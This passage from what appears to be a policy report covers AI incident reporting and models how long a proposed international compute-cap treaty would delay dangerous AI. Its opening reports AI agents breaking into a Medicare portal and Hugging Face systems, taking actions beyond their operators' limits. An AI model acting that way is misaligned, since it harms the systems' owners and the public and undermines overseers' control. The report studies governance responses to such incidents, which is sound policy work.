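| Until they confirmed the flaw on 15 September | 4 | Perhaps, with direct technical contact |

A 72-hour deadline would have saved about 26 of the 88 days. OpenAI seems to have chosen to delay, and a plan could have settled that choice in advance. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Earlier notice would have let Services Australia start fixing the flaw weeks sooner, before somebody with worse intentions found it, though it would not have stopped the agent, which broke in within about an hour.

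The plan would have helped only if its trigger covered the incident. A trigger that required stolen patient records or serious damage would not have covered it. California had a similar problem in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, state officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. The US government's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) has a better trigger. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that it wasn't instructed to take and that violate its operator's limits, whether or not they affect anyone outside.

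The scenario library would also have needed something like the Medicare case. Capability-based planning has a category for it among the cyber scenarios, in which nobody intends the harm and no human approves the action. But if several scenarios fit the same category, Mengesha and colleagues keep the more severe one, which could exclude a case about an agent looking for statistics on skin medicine. A registry should also include some minor incidents, because they are likely to be more common and can reveal the same communication failures as severe ones.

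Governments have since adopted parts of the idea. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that AI developers write down how they would respond to defined scenarios, run drills and set up channels for receiving reports, but these steps are voluntary. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately and is designing a reporting process. Australia has accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting, but *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that this creates no new duty and has no start date.

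A reporting duty for companies would fix only part of what went wrong in Australia. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. Under Mengesha's proposal, Services Australia would also have had to file a plan naming who would read such a warning and whom they would call.

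## A worked test of an agreement to limit AI training

A shared response plan limits the damage after a dangerous model escapes, but some researchers would rather stop anyone from training such a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization, drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They doubt that AI companies will learn to control superintelligence before they build it, so they want to postpone it, for decades if necessary.

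The draft is specific enough to put into a small model. The model below uses invented starting values to illustrate how the methods in this report would apply to such an agreement. Its results are not forecasts.

### What the agreement would do

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and either could veto decisions. Its main limits would apply to the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

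| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train | Restricted or banned |

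Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to Scher and colleagues, a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments would look for hidden chips using intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They could impose sanctions on violators and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects.

The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the frontier in August 2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and because better algorithms will let developers do more with the same amount of computation.

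The agreement has at least seven load-bearing assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| The cap is far below the dangerous level | Dangerous abilities need less training than expected | *M* |
| Research restrictions slow the improvement of algorithms | Researchers continue in secret, or AI systems do the research | *g* |
| Inspectors find nearly all the chips | A government hides a data centre | *f* |
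| Safety researchers finish in time | The problem is harder than expected | *R* |
| Dangerous AI needs many specialized chips | Someone finds a different approach | Left out |
| Existing AI systems cannot do much dangerous research | They are already good enough | Left out |
| The United States and China keep cooperating | One of them withdraws | Left out |

### Two routes to a dangerous system

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what used to take 3 × 10²⁴. If AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of effective compute, a developer could reach that level by waiting for better algorithms while obeying the cap, or by training outside the agreement.

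Four quantities describe the situation:

- *M* is how many times higher the dangerous level is than the cap.
- *g* is the yearly gain from better algorithms. If *g* is 3, the same training run is worth three times as much after a year.
- *f* is the size of the largest outside project at the start, as a fraction of the dangerous level. Its hardware grows by a factor of 1.5 a year.
- *R* is the number of years that safety researchers need.

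After *t* years, a project at the cap has gained a factor of *g*ᵗ. It reaches the dangerous level when *g*ᵗ = *M*. An outside project also gains from hardware, so it gets there when (1.5*g*)ᵗ = 1/*f*. Taking logarithms gives the two times:

projects under the cap: ln *M* ÷ ln *g*

projects outside: ln(1/*f*) ÷ ln(1.5*g*)

The delay *D* is the smaller of the two, since one dangerous system is enough. The agreement succeeds if *D* is at least *R*.

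The planned case has *M* = 100, *g* = 3 and *f* = 0.001. The table shows what happens if algorithms improve twice as fast, the outside project starts ten times larger, or both.

| What fails | Years under the cap | Years outside | Delay *D* | Succeeds if *R* = 4? | Chance of success if *R* is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.19 | 4.59 | 4.19 | Yes | 64% |
| *g* is 6 | 2.57 | 3.14 | 2.57 | No | 31% |
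| *f* is 0.01 | 4.19 | 3.06 | 3.06 | No | 41% |
| Both | 2.57 | 2.10 | 2.10 | No | 22% |

The delay shrinks gradually, and half of it remains even with both failures. But if safety work needs exactly four years, any one of these failures is enough to prevent success, which makes the loss of benefit a threshold loss. The last column instead assumes that *R* is equally likely to be anywhere from one to six years. The chance of success is then (*D* − 1) ÷ 5, and it falls in steps. Whether the loss looks gradual or sudden therefore depends on how much the planner knows about *R*.

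Testing the failure of only one assumption at a time can also mislead. If safety work needs two and a half years, the agreement still allows enough time when algorithms improve faster than assumed (2.57 years) or when an outside project is larger than assumed (3.06 years), but not when both happen (2.10 years).

### Which futures fail?

To use scenario discovery, suppose *R* is 3 and each of the other three quantities can take two values, which gives eight futures. *M* is either 100 or 1,000, where 1,000 means a cap one-tenth as high.

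| *M* | *g* | *f* | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.001 | 4.19 | Succeeds |
| 100 | 3 | 0.01 | 3.06 | Succeeds |
| 100 | 6 | 0.001 | 2.57 | Fails |
| 100 | 6 | 0.01 | 2.10 | Fails |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.001 | 4.59 | Succeeds |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.01 | 3.06 | Succeeds |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.001 | 3.14 | Succeeds |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.01 | 2.10 | Fails |

Three of the eight futures fail, and all three have *g* = 6. The box "*g* is 6" has a coverage of 1 because it contains every failure, and a density of 0.75 because three of its four futures fail. Adding "*f* is 0.01" raises the density to 1 but lowers the coverage to 0.67.

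With eight futures, a person can find these boxes without PRIM, the search algorithm from the Californian water study. The table also shows that replacing "*f* is 0.01" with "*M* is 100" gives exactly the same coverage and density, so reporting only one of the two boxes would leave out half of the explanation. The full rule is that the agreement fails if algorithms improve sixfold a year and either the cap is too high or the outside project is too large.

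Fast algorithmic progress matters most because it shortens both routes, while a lower cap affects only the developers who obey it and better inspections affect only those who don't.

### How much error can the agreement tolerate?

An info-gap analyst would ask how wrong the estimates can be before the delay falls below *R*. The next table varies *g* and *f* separately and keeps everything else as planned. The last column converts *f* into chips, using a dangerous level of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the cap of 10²⁴ multiplied by an *M* of 100. It also assumes that one H100 performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, based on Scher and colleagues' figures for 16 chips.

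| Years needed (*R*) | Largest *g* tolerated | Largest *f* tolerated | Hidden H100s running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.16 | 0.0024 | 8 |
| 3 | 4.64 | 0.011 | 35 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.049 | 160 |

With an estimate of 3 for *g*, the margin for error is 0.16 if safety work needs four years, 1.64 if it needs three, and 7 if it needs two. The limits on *g* don't depend on this estimate, so someone who expects *g* to be 6 can use the same table to see that the agreement works only if *R* is well below 3. This avoids part of Sniedovich's objection to relying on one doubtful estimate, although the limits still depend on the values chosen for *M* and *f*.

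The planned case seems much too optimistic about hidden projects. An *f* of 0.001 amounts to about three H100s running for a year. The agreement lets anyone own 16 without monitoring, and eight would be too many if *R* is 4. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. A government that hid 1,000 H100s would start at an *f* of about 0.3, and the delay would be about nine months.

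A higher dangerous level would improve the result. At 10²⁸ FLOP, the same 1,000 chips would give a delay of 3.8 years. A lower level would shorten the delay both by reducing *M* and by increasing *f*. If it were 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶, *M* would be 10, the small outside project would start at 0.01, and the delay would fall from 4.19 years to 2.10. An analyst who varied *M* and *f* independently would miss this link.

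### How fast do algorithms improve?

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or data. The model's *g* is the yearly rate of that fall. Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3, from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. That study covered 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large datasets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study.

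More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses scores on 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, it compares models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family had the same algorithms and data but different amounts of compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The best models also improved by 0.297 points a year for reasons that compute did not explain. The implied yearly gain is a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

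This estimate is fragile because small changes in the 0.168 figure change it a lot. Using only the Llama 2 models gives an estimate of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues' full range is 1 to 50. When they followed the models with the most efficient algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate was 9.

They also estimated that capability would rise by about 0.3 points a year if training compute stopped growing, compared with 0.55 points a year at the frontier recently. A cap on compute alone would therefore let progress continue at more than half its recent rate. This supports Scher and colleagues' unpopular decision to restrict research as well.

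MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher estimate. It measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model had fallen since 2023, and two ways of averaging the data gave factors of 16 and 60 per year. The author expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between 2 and 200. A commenter objected that two inefficient models had driven the result. When the author removed them, the 60 fell to 44 and the 16 did not change, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Other doubts remain, because developers may have trained recent models to do well on the tests, and reasoning models partly replace training with extra computation when they answer.

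Catching up is easier than going first, since a developer can train a new model on the output of a better one. The right value of *g* therefore depends on whether anyone has built a dangerous system by the time the agreement begins. If not, the slower frontier rate applies. Otherwise, others may be able to copy the system at the catch-up rate, and a *g* of 20 would give a delay of only about a year and a half.

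The agreement might itself reduce *g*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many historical gains appear only at large scale, so estimates from large models can greatly overstate what is possible in small ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as partly a result of spending on compute, in which case less compute would also slow that progress. If *g* fell to 2, the planned delay would grow to 6.3 years.

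AI systems that do research could push *g* the other way. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this finding, because Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Faster development also doesn't necessarily mean that *g* doubled, since a company can speed up in other ways.

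In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains in capability had come from better algorithms, not just more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He added that progress could accelerate as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. Since June, Anthropic had recommended regulating models from 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶.

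The disclosure also affects *M*. If the dangerous level were 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, *M* would be 30 and the planned delay would fall to 3.1 years. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the news really bad for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, which the disclosure does not show.

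On this evidence, 3 is a reasonable value for *g* only if the research restrictions work. If algorithms would otherwise improve sixfold a year, the restrictions have to cut that to threefold to reach the planned case. A test of the real agreement should include values of *g* up to at least 20.

### Preparing a fallback

Suppose governments prepare a fallback that cuts *R* from 4 years to 3, for instance by funding the safety research before the agreement starts or by settling in advance on a narrower goal that researchers could reach sooner. They could also lower the cap tenfold, which would raise *M* to 1,000.

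| Strategy | Nothing fails | *g* is 6 | *f* is 0.01 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Cut *R* to 3 | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Lower the cap tenfold | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Cut *R* to 3 and lower the cap | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

Cutting *R* is enough for the larger outside project, with only about three weeks to spare, but not for faster algorithms. Lowering the cap alone handles neither failure, but the two measures together handle either failure when it occurs alone. A planner who tested each measure separately might have dismissed the lower cap as useless. Neither measure is enough if both assumptions fail, because the outside project then takes only 2.10 years and ignores the cap. Governments would then have to find more of the hidden chips, slow the algorithms or need less time.

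Governments could wait for a signpost before lowering the cap. In the model, a tenfold cut adds the same time on the capped route whether it comes at the start or later, as long as nobody has reached the dangerous level. Under the draft agreement, the technical director could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

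Measuring *g* in time would be harder. The technical body would see the approved training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so it could track how capable models of a fixed size were becoming. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38 percent of the cases where nothing had changed. If an alarm was correct, a country that disliked the agreement could still cite this error rate to justify ignoring it.

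AI companies have proposed other indicators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee them, and how companies divide their compute. A rise in the share of research done by AI could give warning before *g* increased. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea but pointed out that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage where models learn to solve problems and write code. Algorithms could therefore improve in that stage without changing the indicator.

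### What the model leaves out

The model assumes steady progress, but a single discovery can bring years' worth of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A discovery of that size on the first day would reduce the planned delay from 4.19 years to 2.40. A new approach that did not need specialized chips could defeat the agreement altogether.

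The test also simplifies hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. A growth rate of 1.5 therefore assumes that the outside project also spends about 15 percent more each year. The project could grow faster with government support, or stop growing if export controls worked. The paper also notes that monitoring has to cover more compute as algorithms and chips improve. To give the same protection after two years, a cluster limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about two at a *g* of 3, and to less than one at a *g* of 6. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider neither clearly possible nor desirable.

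*R* is the least certain quantity, and the model treats it as unrelated to the others. But AI systems that speed up research on algorithms might also speed up safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone should count on this, and warn that even a five-year pause might not be long enough. The cap could also slow safety work that needs larger models, although the agreement allows exceptions for safety evaluations.

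The model counts the whole period before a dangerous system appears, but some of that time would have passed anyway. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Suppose the best models start at a tenth of the dangerous level. With *g* at 3, they would reach that level in about ten months without an agreement, so the agreement would add 3.3 years, not 4.19.

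The model also leaves out enforcement. It assumes the outside project grows undisturbed, whereas in reality governments might find it and shut it down, or their attempt to do so might start a war. The model also leaves out what people would give up, such as medical advances from more capable AI, and the danger that governments would misuse their new powers to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that these losses and risks are real but consider the race to superintelligence worse. A government that disagreed could still use the calculation of how long the agreement would last, but it would need a different measure of success.
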